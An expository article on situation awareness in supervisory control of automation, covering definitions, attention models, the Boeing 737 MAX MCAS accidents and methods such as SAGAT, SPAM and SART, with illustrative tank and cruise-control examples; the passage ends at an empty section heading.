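# Situation awareness in supervisory control: how interfaces shape what operators can predict about automation

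## Supervisory control and the meaning of situation awareness

In supervisory control, a person, called the supervisor or operator, sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed, while the automation handles the moment-to-moment control. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators of power stations and chemical plants, drivers using cruise control and, more recently, people who manage software agents. Situation awareness is what the supervisor knows about the system: what it has done, what it is doing, what it will probably do next, and what all of this depends on.

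Situation awareness matters in supervisory control because supervisors rarely handle the system directly. They learn most of what they know about it from instruments and screens, so what these show largely determines how much of the system's behaviour they can predict. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have studied this problem since the 1980s, at first with simulators and accident reports and later also with mathematical tests of whether a display shows enough.

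### From steering to supervising

In manual control, a person continually adjusts a machine in response to what it does. A driver on a winding road sees the car drift, turns the wheel, sees the result and corrects again. Engineers analysed driver and car as a single loop because the behaviour of either makes little sense without the other. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop of nine experts, describes how the person moved from controlling the machine directly to supervising a computer, once computers could read the sensors and drive the machinery themselves.

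Under their strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by measuring, acting and measuring again. In a looser sense, the term also covers a computer that only condenses data for display, or that turns a broad command into detailed actions without checking the outcome. The two arrangements can look identical to the supervisor, because she sees and acts through the computer either way. A screen may show "valve open" because the computer measured the valve's position, or only because it sent the command.

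The name comes from the workplace. A supervisor of people gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and hand back a summary of the results. Automated subsystems take the place of the staff. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who chaired the workshop, divides what is left for the person into five tasks:

- **Plan:** decide what the computer should control, and when to start and stop it.
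- **Instruct:** enter that plan into the computer.
- **Monitor:** watch the automatic operation and adjust the set points, the target values that the controllers hold.
- **Intervene:** break into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, or take over by hand in an emergency or for repairs.
- **Learn:** draw from experience whatever will make the next plan better.

These tasks operate on different timescales. Monitoring and its small adjustments form an inner loop with little or no delay. Intervention leads back to new instructions more slowly, and learning feeds into planning only after a long delay. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open", which reverses the automatic closing. At the other end of the range is a nuclear power station, where an automatic safeguard responds to extreme abnormalities, but the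 operator must take the follow-up actions and fully manage less threatening failures.

One supervisor can direct many low-level controllers but, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, cannot be aware of everything that happens in them at once. The layers of such a system are loosely coupled, and each largely lacks information about the others. This is efficient in normal operation but can make the state of the system very hard to establish during a fault. The workshop's ideal was therefore a system that gives the supervisor all the information appropriate to a decision and no more, in the form easiest to understand. It would also alert her to conditions that need attention and suggest actions, or at least show the likely results of the alternatives. The report describes the ability to foresee the consequences of an action, whether a person or an automatic controller initiates it, as fundamental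 to the notion of control, and as something expected to reside partly in the computer's model of the system and partly in the operator's head.

### Interface, mode and mental model

An interface is everything through which the supervisor receives information from the system and gives it commands. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) uses the term "explicit knowledge" for what an operator learns directly from the interface. For example, a competent driver knows she is going 40 miles per hour because the speedometer shows it. In *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems*, Vinod, Thorpe and colleagues (2020) use "interface" more narrowly to mean the system's output to its user, and set aside how that output looks on a screen. They note that too much information can overwhelm people, while too little can make a system seem non-deterministic. It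 then appears to act differently in what look like the same circumstances, because the display omits the difference between them.

Often the missing item is a mode, a setting that determines how the automation responds to commands and events. In a paper on automated cockpits in *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods count at least five ways a pilot can change altitude through the flight management system, the computer that flies a programmed route. Each gives the computer a different share of the work. To predict what the aircraft will do next, a pilot has to know which one is active and how it flies the aircraft.

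That second item is part of her mental model, her beliefs about how the system works, which she uses to interpret displays and make predictions. Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness appears in the same collection, uses William Rouse and Nancy Morris's definition of mental models as the mechanisms by which people describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and observed states, and predict its future states. Endsley distinguishes this general knowledge from the "situation model", a picture of the system's current state. A pilot may have an excellent mental model of the autopilot and still be wrong about which mode it is in.

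### Endsley's definition and its rivals

Pilots had the idea of situation awareness before psychologists did. *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions* (Uhlarik and Comerford, 2002) traces it to flight instructors' long-held belief that a flight goes well when the pilot "has the big picture". Military and civil aviation made it a research topic during the 1980s. Endsley published her definition late in that decade, and others soon offered their own. Richard Pew told the Orlando conference that the interest came from a suspicion that advanced automation was taking situation awareness away.

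The popularity of the phrase ran ahead of its meaning. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes the complaint of Sarter and Woods, who had written in 1991 that the phrase was ubiquitous and "a commonly accepted definition is still missing". Endsley's journal article of 1995 came closest to supplying one. Hers is the most commonly cited definition, according to Uhlarik and Comerford, though many researchers do not accept it, and by one count the nine articles in a special issue of the journal *Human Factors* each defined the term differently. (Some researchers doubt that the concept explains anything at all, a dispute bound up with how to measure it.)

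Endsley defines situation awareness as three levels, each building on the one before: perception (noticing what is present in the surroundings at the time), comprehension (understanding what it means) and projection (anticipating what it will do shortly afterwards). Uhlarik and Comerford illustrate the levels with a pilot approaching high ground. She has perception if she sees the terrain, comprehension if she recognises it as a hazard, and projection if she can estimate when the aircraft would hit it, and so when she must turn. A person can reach one level without reaching the next. In her chapter for Gilson and colleagues, Endsley observes that a novice may notice the same facts as an experienced operator but be far worse at putting them together.

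The scheme is still in everyday use. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, tells designers to begin by listing what operators must observe and understand, including machine states, transitions between modes and the status of interlocks (devices that block an action until some condition holds). The guide gives the three levels different names, but its sample questions match them closely: where the beamline is now, why a cavity is overheating, and whether the beam will stay stable.

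Endsley limits the concept of situation awareness in two ways. First, it is a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it, so it depends on whether a pilot knows about the terrain, not on how she found out. Second, it includes only information that changes. In a study of air traffic controllers, Endsley and a co-author included the current positions of aircraft but not the number of airports in the sector.

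Kip Smith and Peter Hancock reject the first boundary. They define situation awareness as "adaptive, externally-directed consciousness", meaning a capacity to keep finding out what the task requires and to act on it. A person's knowledge directs their search for information, and what they find revises that knowledge. Their best evidence is that experienced controllers often notice when they are "losing the picture". Something in these controllers must therefore be checking the picture as well as holding it, and Smith and Hancock call that something situation awareness. They add that the goals and the standard of performance must come from the task environment, because if people set their own, whatever they happened to notice would count as perfect awareness.

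Endsley defines situation awareness as a product, while Smith and Hancock define it as the ability that generates that product. Uhlarik and Comerford see a weakness in tying awareness to competent performance, since the operator may look competent because an automated system is doing the task. This is normal in supervisory control, so a smoothly running plant is poor evidence that anyone in the control room understands it. Endsley's definition therefore suits supervisory control better, because it concerns what the person knows.

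Her second boundary suits supervisory control less well. A rule built into the automation does not change from minute to minute, so she would assign it to the mental model, which informs awareness but is not part of it. Yet supervisors who don't know the rule cannot predict what the automation will do next, however well they read the gauges. Sarter and Woods, writing for Gilson and colleagues, are less strict. They want the supervisor to stay aware of which modes are active, which are armed (waiting for a trigger), and the "contingent interactions" between external events and the behaviour of each mode.

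A wider sense of situation awareness includes five kinds of knowledge. Three concern the system's past, present and likely future states. The fourth is knowledge of contingencies, the if-then rules that determine what the automation will do when something happens. The fifth is knowledge of dependencies, the ways one part of a system relies on or changes with another. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* gives the example of a tank whose cover must stay shut until the pressure inside has dropped below a fixed level. The wider sense blurs a useful distinction between what people learn in training and what they pick up on the job, but it includes everything people need to make predictions. An interface can also display a contingency or a dependency as readily as it can display a speed.

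### A car on an exit ramp

Adaptive cruise control shows how the five kinds differ. Transport Canada's *Adaptive cruise control*, a page for drivers, describes a sensor at the front of the car that monitors the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. The system adjusts the car's speed to maintain the cruising speed and minimum gap that the driver has chosen.

Suppose a driver sets her car's adaptive cruise control to 110 km/h on the motorway. When she comes up behind a lorry doing 80, her car slows to match it. She follows the lorry onto her exit ramp. The lorry then turns off, and her car accelerates towards 110 km/h without any fault in the system. This is an automation surprise, an event in which automation does something its supervisor did not expect. Knowing any one of several facts could have prevented her surprise.

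| Kind of knowledge | The fact in this case |
|---|---|
| Past | She set 110 km/h on the motorway and has not changed it; the car slowed only when it reached the lorry. |
| Present | Cruise control is still on, its target is still 110, and it is following the lorry. |
| Contingency | If the sensor detects no vehicle ahead, the car accelerates to the set speed. |
| Dependency | The car's 80 km/h comes from the lorry's speed; the ramp has nothing to do with it. |
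| Future | The lorry is indicating; in a few seconds the lane will be clear and the car will head for 110. |

The last row follows from the others. Drivers can look up the contingency, since Honda's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow*, part of an owner's manual, gives almost exactly this rule. A driver who knows the rule and the target, and sees the lorry's indicator, can work out the whole event in advance. She can read the target on the dashboard, if it is displayed there, or remember setting it. If she doesn't know the rule, she might take the figure 110 on the dashboard for an upper limit.

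From the dependency alone, the driver can predict that the car will not stay at 80 km/h once the lorry has gone, but not what its new speed will be. A driver who does not know about the dependency may well assume that the car slowed down for the ramp. She cannot discover the mistake from the speedometer, which reads 80 km/h whether the car slowed for the lorry or for the bend. The mistake matters because braking distance and the sideways force in a given bend both grow with the square of speed, so at 110 km/h each is nearly 90 per cent greater than at 80.

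*2009 xlr*, the owner's manual for a Cadillac sports car, warns that the system may lose track of the vehicle ahead on an exit ramp and accelerate to the set speed. A driver who has learned the contingency "if the lorry leaves, the car speeds up" will not expect this, because the lorry is still in plain view. Her rule is nearly right, but the real condition is that the sensor stops detecting the lorry. She can correct the rule if she knows the dependency behind it, which is that the whole function relies on one sensor's view of the road.

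The car's response can also depend on what the vehicle ahead was hiding. Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* describes a moving vehicle that turns away to reveal a stationary one. If the car is following at less than about 30 km/h, it brakes for the stationary vehicle. Above that speed, it ignores the stationary vehicle and accelerates to the stored speed, so the driver must brake. A driver who has often felt such a car stop itself behind a queue in town has good reason to expect the same at the end of a ramp, but at 80 km/h she would be wrong.

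## How a supervisor predicts what automation will do

A supervisor reads the displays, interprets the readings with her mental model, and then runs the model forward to predict what should happen next. She compares what the automation does with what she expected, and if the two differ, she corrects her understanding of the current state or her mental model. Errors carry over from one step to the next. She cannot interpret a reading she never took, and if she misjudges the current state, her prediction will be wrong even if her reasoning is sound.

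### Where supervisors look

Nobody can watch every display at once, so supervisors sample them. John Senders proposed that attention depends strongly on a display's bandwidth, roughly how much and how fast its information changes. Byrne and Kirlik, who modelled pilots' attention using NASA data, call his work pioneering. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his collaborators built on it in the SEEV model, named after four factors:

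- **Salience:** how strongly the display catches the eye. A flashing light has more of it than a steady one.
- **Effort:** the cost of moving the eyes and attention to the display.
- **Expectancy:** how likely the supervisor thinks it is that she will find something new there.
- **Value:** how much that information matters to her task.

A common form of the model adds them up:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

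P(A) is the tendency to look at area A. The capital letters are the four factors, and the small letters are their weights. Effort has a minus sign because it discourages looking. The result is a relative score, so a display's share of attention is its score divided by the total for all displays.

Suppose a plant operator has two displays, a graph of the level in a tank and a light showing whether a pump is running. The numbers below are illustrative. They are on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is set to 1.

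| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level graph, straight ahead | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Pump light, on a side panel | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The pump light matters more but gets only 26 per cent of her attention. Moving it next to the graph cuts the effort to 0.1 and raises its share to 37 per cent. If it also flashes whenever the pump starts or stops, raising its salience to 0.9 at that moment, it scores slightly higher than the graph. Some versions of the model multiply expectancy by value instead of adding them. This reduces the light's share in its original position, because a high value has little effect when the operator expects no new information.

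In a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit, Wickens, Sebok and Bzost found a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and the way pilots distributed their attention. An extended version, N-SEEV (the N is for "noticing"), predicted differences in how quickly and accurately pilots noticed mode indications, with correlations above 0.95. These figures compare displays or experimental conditions, so they don't show that the model can predict whether a particular pilot will notice a particular event.

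Unexpected events are the hard case because expectancy is low by definition. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) therefore tested N-SEEV against a meta-analysis of 25 studies that recorded how often pilots missed unexpected events. Designers can also use such models before building anything. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) put SEEV into MIDAS, NASA's software for simulating human operators, where it directs the simulated person's gaze. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2016), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, recommend using such models to narrow down the possible layouts of a workspace.

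### What a reading means

To interpret a reading, a supervisor must have the relevant knowledge in mind when she sees it. Adams and Pew, in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* (1990), divide a pilot's memory by how quickly she can use it. The few items she is thinking about now are in "explicit focus". The rest of her picture of the current situation is in "implicit focus", where she can retrieve it quickly. Everything else she knows is latent, and takes effort or a strong cue to retrieve.

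A pilot following the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path, will thus notice at once if the aircraft strays from it. She will also respond fairly quickly to an odd engine noise, but she will be unprepared for an unrelated radio message just before touchdown. Adams and Pew took this scheme from research on how people understand written text, so these predictions are reasonable extrapolations, not measurements from a cockpit.

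Adams and Pew give a crash at Detroit as an example of misinterpretation. Air traffic control interrupted the crew's checklist before they had verified the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. A change of runway and confusion over the taxiway then distracted them, and they took off with the flaps still up. They had also been warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. When the aircraft failed to climb properly, they thought windshear was the cause and responded to that. According to Adams and Pew, the aircraft could have become airborne even without flaps if it had been handled properly.

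The Detroit crew had a wrong picture of their situation. Lloyd Hitchcock, an air traffic control specialist writing in the collection edited by Gilson and colleagues, doubted that people in such accidents are ever without some idea of the world around them. He argued that faulty pictures cause far more trouble than missing ones.

### Running the model forward

Adams and Pew point out that the classic estimate of short-term memory, about seven items, comes from experiments with unrelated, often meaningless items, whereas an experienced operator's knowledge is densely linked. A familiar signal brings to mind the contingencies and exceptions that go with it. In an unfamiliar situation, the operator has to work these out consciously, which is slow and takes attention away from everything else.

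Extending a trend takes much less effort. If the tank is 60 per cent full and the level is rising by two percentage points a minute, it will be full in 20 minutes. The operator needs only the level and its rate of change, and the graph shows both.

Suppose the controller opens a drain when the level reaches 80 per cent, but only if the pump is running. To predict the level in 20 minutes, the supervisor must remember the threshold and the condition, know whether the pump is on, and estimate how fast the drain works. Each further yes-or-no condition can double the number of possible futures, so five conditions allow up to 32. This helps explain why people extend the current trend on the graph and miss the point where a rule will change it.

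Experience may not correct them. For the first ten minutes, an operator who knows about the drain and one who doesn't will make the same correct forecast. If the level rarely reaches 80 per cent, the second operator can keep forecasting correctly for years. The driver on the exit ramp was in the same position until the lorry turned off.

When a prediction fails, the supervisor cannot tell from the mismatch alone whether an instrument is wrong, she has misjudged the current state, or her model of the automation is missing a rule. To find out, she may have to change one thing and watch what happens, if there is time.

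### Three causes of a failed prediction

Suppose the drain opens and surprises the operator because she did not account for the pump. This has three possible explanations, each requiring a different remedy.

No display showed whether the pump was running, so telling the operator to be more vigilant would not help. The plant needs an indicator because the pump's state changes and can't be taught in advance. If she lacked the rule about the drain, a manual or a training session could have supplied it, because that rule is fixed.

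**The fact was available, but she did not notice it.** The designer can move the pump light closer, make its changes more conspicuous or remove displays that compete with it. Training can teach her to check the light at the moment it matters, whenever the level passes 70 per cent. But people come to expect no change from a light that almost always shows the same thing, and they stop looking at it, so the habit probably needs refreshing.

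The supervisor saw that the pump was on but did not realize how this would affect the drain. A label beside the level graph reading "drain will open at 80%" would help, provided it appears only when the pump is running. A brighter pump light would not help, because she had already seen that the pump was on. In training, she could predict what the tank will do with the pump on and with it off, then watch both to check her predictions.

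If an attentive person could have found the fact on the interface, the next question is whether this operator would have predicted correctly had someone pointed it out in time. If so, she failed to notice it, and if not, she did not understand it.

### Pilots' errors in incident reports

Debra Jones and Mica Endsley classified pilots' errors by Endsley's three levels in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996). About 76 per cent were errors of perception, according to *Cognitive States Matter*, a paper on displays for drivers. This category covers distraction, narrowed attention and high workload, but also cases in which the interface did not provide the information clearly, so it includes errors in which pilots had little chance of seeing the information as well as those in which they overlooked it.

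The order of the levels also raises perception's share of the recorded errors. Suppose each level fails 30 per cent of the time, and a coder records only the first failure in each of 100 situations. She will record 30 errors of perception, 21 of comprehension in the remaining 70 situations, and about 15 of projection in the remaining 49. Perception then accounts for 46 per cent of the errors, although all three levels are equally unreliable. This invented example falls short of 76 per cent, so it can't fully account for that result, but it shows that the percentages are not failure rates.

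Coders also know in hindsight which fact mattered, whereas the pilot had to pick it out from all the others. They cannot easily tell why the pilot missed it. If a faulty mental model leads a pilot not to look at a display, the coder will record an error of perception. Hitchcock's faulty pictures and Jones and Endsley's 76 per cent may therefore partly describe the same events. Incident reports also leave out flights on which a pilot missed something without consequence.

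Reports are good evidence that a kind of failure occurs outside the laboratory, and they can help identify displays worth testing in experiments. They are much weaker evidence of how common each cause is.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 (Albright, 2019). Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs that had received false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

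The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its handling at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. One purpose was to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian inquiry into the Lion Air crash.

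MCAS followed a contingency in which it trimmed the nose down if the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was high. This contingency had a dependency, because MCAS took the angle of attack from a single sensor. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the investigators, who listed the reliance on one sensor among the contributing factors. Pilots could not have learned about the contingency or the dependency from Boeing's flight manuals and training, which did not mention MCAS.

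The day before the crash, an engineer replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor. The new one read about 21 degrees too high, and nothing in the cockpit showed that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing's certified design included an "AOA DISAGREE" message on every MAX, but the software produced it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing judged that the missing message was not a safety issue and left the correction for the next display update. Pilots who knew the message from older 737s had no way of knowing that it would not appear, so they could reasonably have taken its absence to mean that the sensors agreed.

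The crew of Flight 610 had symptoms of a problem from the moment the nose wheel left the runway. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages indicated that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. KNKT notes that the answers could not show which readings were correct, because the controller's altitude figure came from the aircraft itself and the radar showed ground speed rather than airspeed.

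When the crew first retracted the flaps, the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down for about ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, which removed one of the conditions MCAS needs to activate. Almost three minutes after the first retraction, the flaps were fully up again and MCAS resumed. It activated roughly every 15 seconds for the next four minutes, and the captain countered it each time by trimming nose-up. The voice recorder captured no discussion of this second retraction. A crew that knew MCAS depended on the flaps being up could have predicted what raising them would do, but this crew had to discover the link while dealing with a shaking control column, several warnings and a stream of instructions from the controller.

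Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer without mentioning the need to keep trimming. MCAS moved the trim for eight seconds, and the first officer reversed only a small part of the movement. He was soon pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft still descended. Even with cockpit recordings and flight data, KNKT could not determine what the captain had noticed or understood, or why he had said nothing. He may not have realised how much he was trimming, been too busy to mention it, or thought the need was obvious.

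Boeing assumed that a crew would readily recognise unintended stabiliser movement, respond within three seconds and trim it out. Its engineers and test pilots therefore considered repeated MCAS activations no worse than a single one. They never simulated the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS, so they did not see the resulting alarms and stabiliser movement together. KNKT concluded that Boeing should not have relied on pilots to apply the runaway stabiliser procedure from memory, because the transition training did not cover it again and no cockpit indication directed them to it.

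The evening before the accident, a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, though they did not know about MCAS either. Their success lends some support to Albright, who worries that blaming the design will obscure the need for better pilot training. KNKT also criticises the accident crew's coordination and the first officer's handling of the aircraft. But the earlier crew had extra help from an engineer, who had told them about the new sensor, and from a third pilot in the cockpit, who warned them that the aircraft was diving. The captain compared the instruments, decided that his own were wrong, and switched off the electric stabiliser trim. When he later switched it back on, the nose dropped, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight.

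He learned from that test how to control the aircraft, but not what was wrong with it. He thought the airspeed problem had caused the column to shake, so he left the shaking out of the maintenance log, along with the runaway stabiliser. The engineer in Jakarta worked from the log, followed a procedure for disagreeing altitude readings that did not test the angle-of-attack values, and released the aircraft for its next flight.

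## How situation awareness is measured

The Lion Air investigators could not ask the captain what he knew. Researchers using a simulator can stop it and ask the operator, and they know the true state of the system at every moment. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which pooled 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, identifies 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Most rely on questions with right and wrong answers, ratings by operators or observers, or recordings of the eyes and body.

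### Freezing the simulation

*Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988) introduced the method that researchers have since tested most thoroughly. The researcher first analyzes the task to list what the operator needs to know, then writes a pool of questions about it. The operator works in a simulator, which stops at a random moment and blanks its displays. The operator answers a batch of the questions from memory, then resumes the task where it stopped. The computer stores the true state of the simulation at the stop, so the researcher can mark each answer right or wrong.

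For a driver using adaptive cruise control, the questions might include:

- What speed is the cruise control set to?
- Is the car following another vehicle?
- If the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, what will your car do?
- Ten seconds from now, will your car be going faster, slower or at the same speed?

The displays go blank so that the driver answers from what she already knew instead of looking it up. The timing is random so that she can't study the dashboard just before a freeze. *Measuring Situation Awareness* collects the current advice, which is to give operators three to five practice trials and to hold the first freeze at least three minutes into a run. Further freezes should come three to six minutes apart, with two or three at the minimum. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and contain about 10 to 15 questions.

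Sarter and Woods objected that stopping the task to ask about it may change the awareness the researcher wants to measure. A driver asked to recall her set speed will probably look at it more often afterwards. Researchers can guard against this by analysing the answers from the first freeze separately, since no earlier question can have influenced them, but this discards most of the data.

Hitchcock, in the collection edited by Gilson and colleagues, worried that scoring operators against the "true" state assumes that the experimenter's version of the situation is the right one. Even altitude, his example, can mean height above the ground or above sea level. A researcher can fix that by rewording the question, but a question such as "Is the aircraft in danger?" is harder to fix, because two experts may look at the same recording and disagree.

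### Timing the answers

In the situation present assessment method, or SPAM, the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible while the operator answers questions. Francis Durso and his colleagues developed it with air traffic controllers in the 1990s. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when she is ready. The researcher then asks a question such as "Will the drain open in the next five minutes?" Researchers use the delay before she accepts as a measure of workload and the time she takes to answer as the measure of awareness.

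The reasoning is that an operator who already knows the answer will give it at once, one who knows where to look will need a few seconds, and one who has lost track will have to search. SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to find a fact, whereas SAGAT counts a fact as unknown if the operator would have to look at the screen for it. This difference matters in supervisory control because an operator doesn't need to memorise the positions of 40 valves if she can check the relevant one at a glance.

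Response time is ambiguous, however, because it includes the time spent reading the question, searching the displays and working out the answer. A careful operator may be slow because she double-checks. Operators can also wait before accepting a question, and if they accept questions only in quiet moments, the researcher learns little about their awareness in busy ones, when they are most likely to lose track of the situation.

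### Asking operators to rate themselves

After a trial, the researcher can simply ask the operator how aware she was. The best-known questionnaire is the situation awareness rating technique, or SART, which R. M. Taylor developed with aircrew. In its full version the operator rates ten items from 1 to 7. Three concern the demands of the situation, such as how complex and changeable it was. Four concern her supply of attention, such as how alert she was and how much capacity she had to spare. The other three concern her understanding, including how much information she had and how good it was. The researcher adds up each group and combines the totals:

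SA = U − (D − S)

The score on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is U − (D − S), where U is the operator's understanding, D is the demand on attention and S is the supply of attention. Demand in excess of supply is subtracted from understanding, while spare attention raises the score. Scores can range from −14 to 46.

Self-ratings of situation awareness can give a higher score to the operator who knows less, because people cannot allow for facts they don't know they have missed. Suppose a plant's pump has quietly stopped, so that a drain two operators were counting on will not open. The first operator has not noticed and still expects the drain to open. She found the shift easy and rates her understanding 18, demand 6 and supply 20, which gives 18 − (6 − 20) = 32. The second has noticed and is working hard to prevent an overflow. Her ratings are 16, 17 and 22, which give 16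 − (17 − 22) = 21.

SART is still useful in practice because it costs almost nothing, doesn't interrupt operators and works in a real control room. Operators' opinions of their own awareness also matter, since someone who wrongly believes she fully understands the situation has little reason to check.

### Eye movements and planted events

An eye tracker records where the operator looks, for how long and in what order. It can show that she never looked at the pump light between 70 and 80 per cent, which is useful evidence if she denies having missed anything. But it can't show that she understood the light when she did look. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, a review by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, compared such recordings with direct measures. Ten studies in the review used SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation with at least one eye-tracking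 measure. Measures of deliberate looking, such as the number of fixations and the time spent on a display, tended to correlate with awareness, while blinking and pupil size did not.

Another approach is to plant an event that an aware operator will handle differently from an unaware one. The experimenter stops the pump without sounding an alarm when the level reaches 70 per cent. An operator who notices, and who knows that the drain needs the pump, should open a bypass valve before the level reaches 80 per cent. The experimenter records whether the operator opens the valve and how soon. The operator answers no questions, so the method gives her no hint about what to watch.

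The response must be one that operators would not make anyway, so experimenters need control trials in which the pump keeps running. If 80 per cent of operators open the bypass when the pump has stopped, and 30 per cent open it when the pump is still running, the 50-point difference is the evidence of awareness. Inaction is harder to interpret, because an operator may have noticed that the pump had stopped and decided that she could wait. Experimenters also can't plant many events in one session, because operators soon start looking for them.

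Researchers in healthcare often ask a trained observer to rate the team instead. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites evidence that observers agree with each other less about situation awareness than about skills such as communication, which makes sense because they can hear communication but have to infer awareness.

### Writing questions about what happens next

Most of what a supervisor needs to predict depends on rules and connections, so a test made up of present values will miss it. Take the tank from the previous section, whose drain opens at 80 per cent only if the pump is running. The level is now 76 per cent and rising by two points a minute, the pump is on, and with the drain open the level falls by three points a minute. At the freeze, the researcher might ask:

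| Kind of knowledge | Question | Correct answer | A revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | Has the pump stopped at any point in the last ten minutes? | No | "Yes" suggests she is remembering an earlier run |
| Present | What is the level now? | 76% | "70%" suggests she last looked three minutes ago |
| Contingency | If the pump stopped now, what would the drain do at 80%? | Stay shut | "Open" means she knows the threshold but not the condition |
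| Dependency | If the level sensor stuck at 76%, would the drain open when the tank was really at 80%? | No | "Yes" means she does not realise the drain relies on that sensor |
| Future | What will the level be in six minutes? | 68% | "88%" means she extended the trend |

The level is at 76 per cent and rising by 2 points a minute. It will reach 80 per cent in two minutes, when the drain opens, and then fall by 3 points a minute for four minutes, to 68. The researcher asks about the level six minutes ahead because the answer then shows how the operator is thinking. An operator who knows about the drain will answer 68, one who extends the trend will answer 88, and one who assumes that nothing will change will answer 76. A forecasting question tests knowledge of a rule only if the rule takes effect before the time in question. If the researcher had asked about one minute ahead, operators who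 extended the trend would have answered 78 whether or not they knew about the drain.

The margin of error should be narrow enough to distinguish these answers. Accepting answers from 65 to 71 allows for small arithmetic errors and still excludes 76. For a present value, the margin should depend on what the operator would do with that value. An error of two points doesn't matter at 40 per cent but may matter at 79.

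Questions about contingencies can easily give away the answer. An operator who is asked "What would the drain do if the pump stopped?" can infer that the pump affects the drain. The researcher can hide the question among decoys, such as one about the inlet temperature, which has no effect. The researcher can also ask for the forecast before mentioning the rule, and ask about the drain both with the pump on and with it off. An operator who thinks the drain always opens at 80 per cent will get one of these two questions right, so only an operator who answers both correctly should get credit for knowing the contingency.

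Dependencies can reach well beyond a single machine. *Situation awareness systems, states and processes* (2015) describes a crisis exercise in which participants worked out that a power cut would disable the wastewater system and moved generators into place before that happened. Researchers could test such a team by asking which services would fail next if a given substation went down, and how soon.

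Yes-or-no questions need a correction for guessing, because about half of those who guess will be right. If 70 per cent of operators get the sensor question right, the proportion who knew the answer may be nearer (70 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 40 per cent. The researcher can also ask how confident the operator is. A confident wrong answer is more worrying than an admitted guess, because an operator who knows she is guessing has a reason to check.

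Comparing an operator's answers can help to show where the operator went wrong, which a single overall mark would not show. An operator who knows the rule and knows that the pump is on, but still forecasts 88 per cent, has not combined the two facts. An operator who knows the rule but thinks the pump is off has missed a reading.

### A worked example

A researcher wants to know whether a label reading "drain will open at 80%" helps operators predict the level. Twenty operators use the plain display and twenty use the display with the label. At each of three freezes, every operator answers eight questions about present values and makes two forecasts. The results below are invented.

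| | Plain display | Display with label |
|---|---|---|
| Present values | 432 of 480 right (90%) | 432 of 480 right (90%) |
| Forecasts | 42 of 120 right (35%) | 84 of 120 right (70%) |
| All questions | 474 of 600 right (79%) | 516 of 600 right (86%) |

The label doubled the number of correct forecasts, but the overall mark rose by only seven points because four-fifths of the questions were about facts the label did not affect. With more questions about present values, the overall gain would have almost disappeared. This is why the advice on SAGAT is to score each level or question separately.

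Wrong answers can also show how operators made their forecasts. If 60 of the 78 wrong forecasts with the plain display are close to the figure that the trend alone would give, most of those operators were extending the line on the graph. If the wrong forecasts are scattered, the operators were probably guessing.

The 120 forecasts in each group are not 120 independent observations, because they come from 20 people. The analysis should therefore average each operator's results first and compare the 20 averages in one group with the 20 in the other. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, 2020) re-examined 38 papers on situation awareness and performance and found that ten treated repeated measurements as if each came from a different person. One paper with ten participants reported a correlation as though it had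 54, which made a weak result look reliable.

Researchers could use SPAM to test the same label by asking operators whether the drain will open and timing their answers. Operators with the plain display might eventually get it right by checking the pump light and remembering the rule, in which case the label would save time without improving accuracy. A planted pump failure would also test whether operators notice when the label disappears. Operators who come to rely on the label could become slower to check the pump itself, and neither the forecasts nor the response times above would reveal this.

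### How the measures compare

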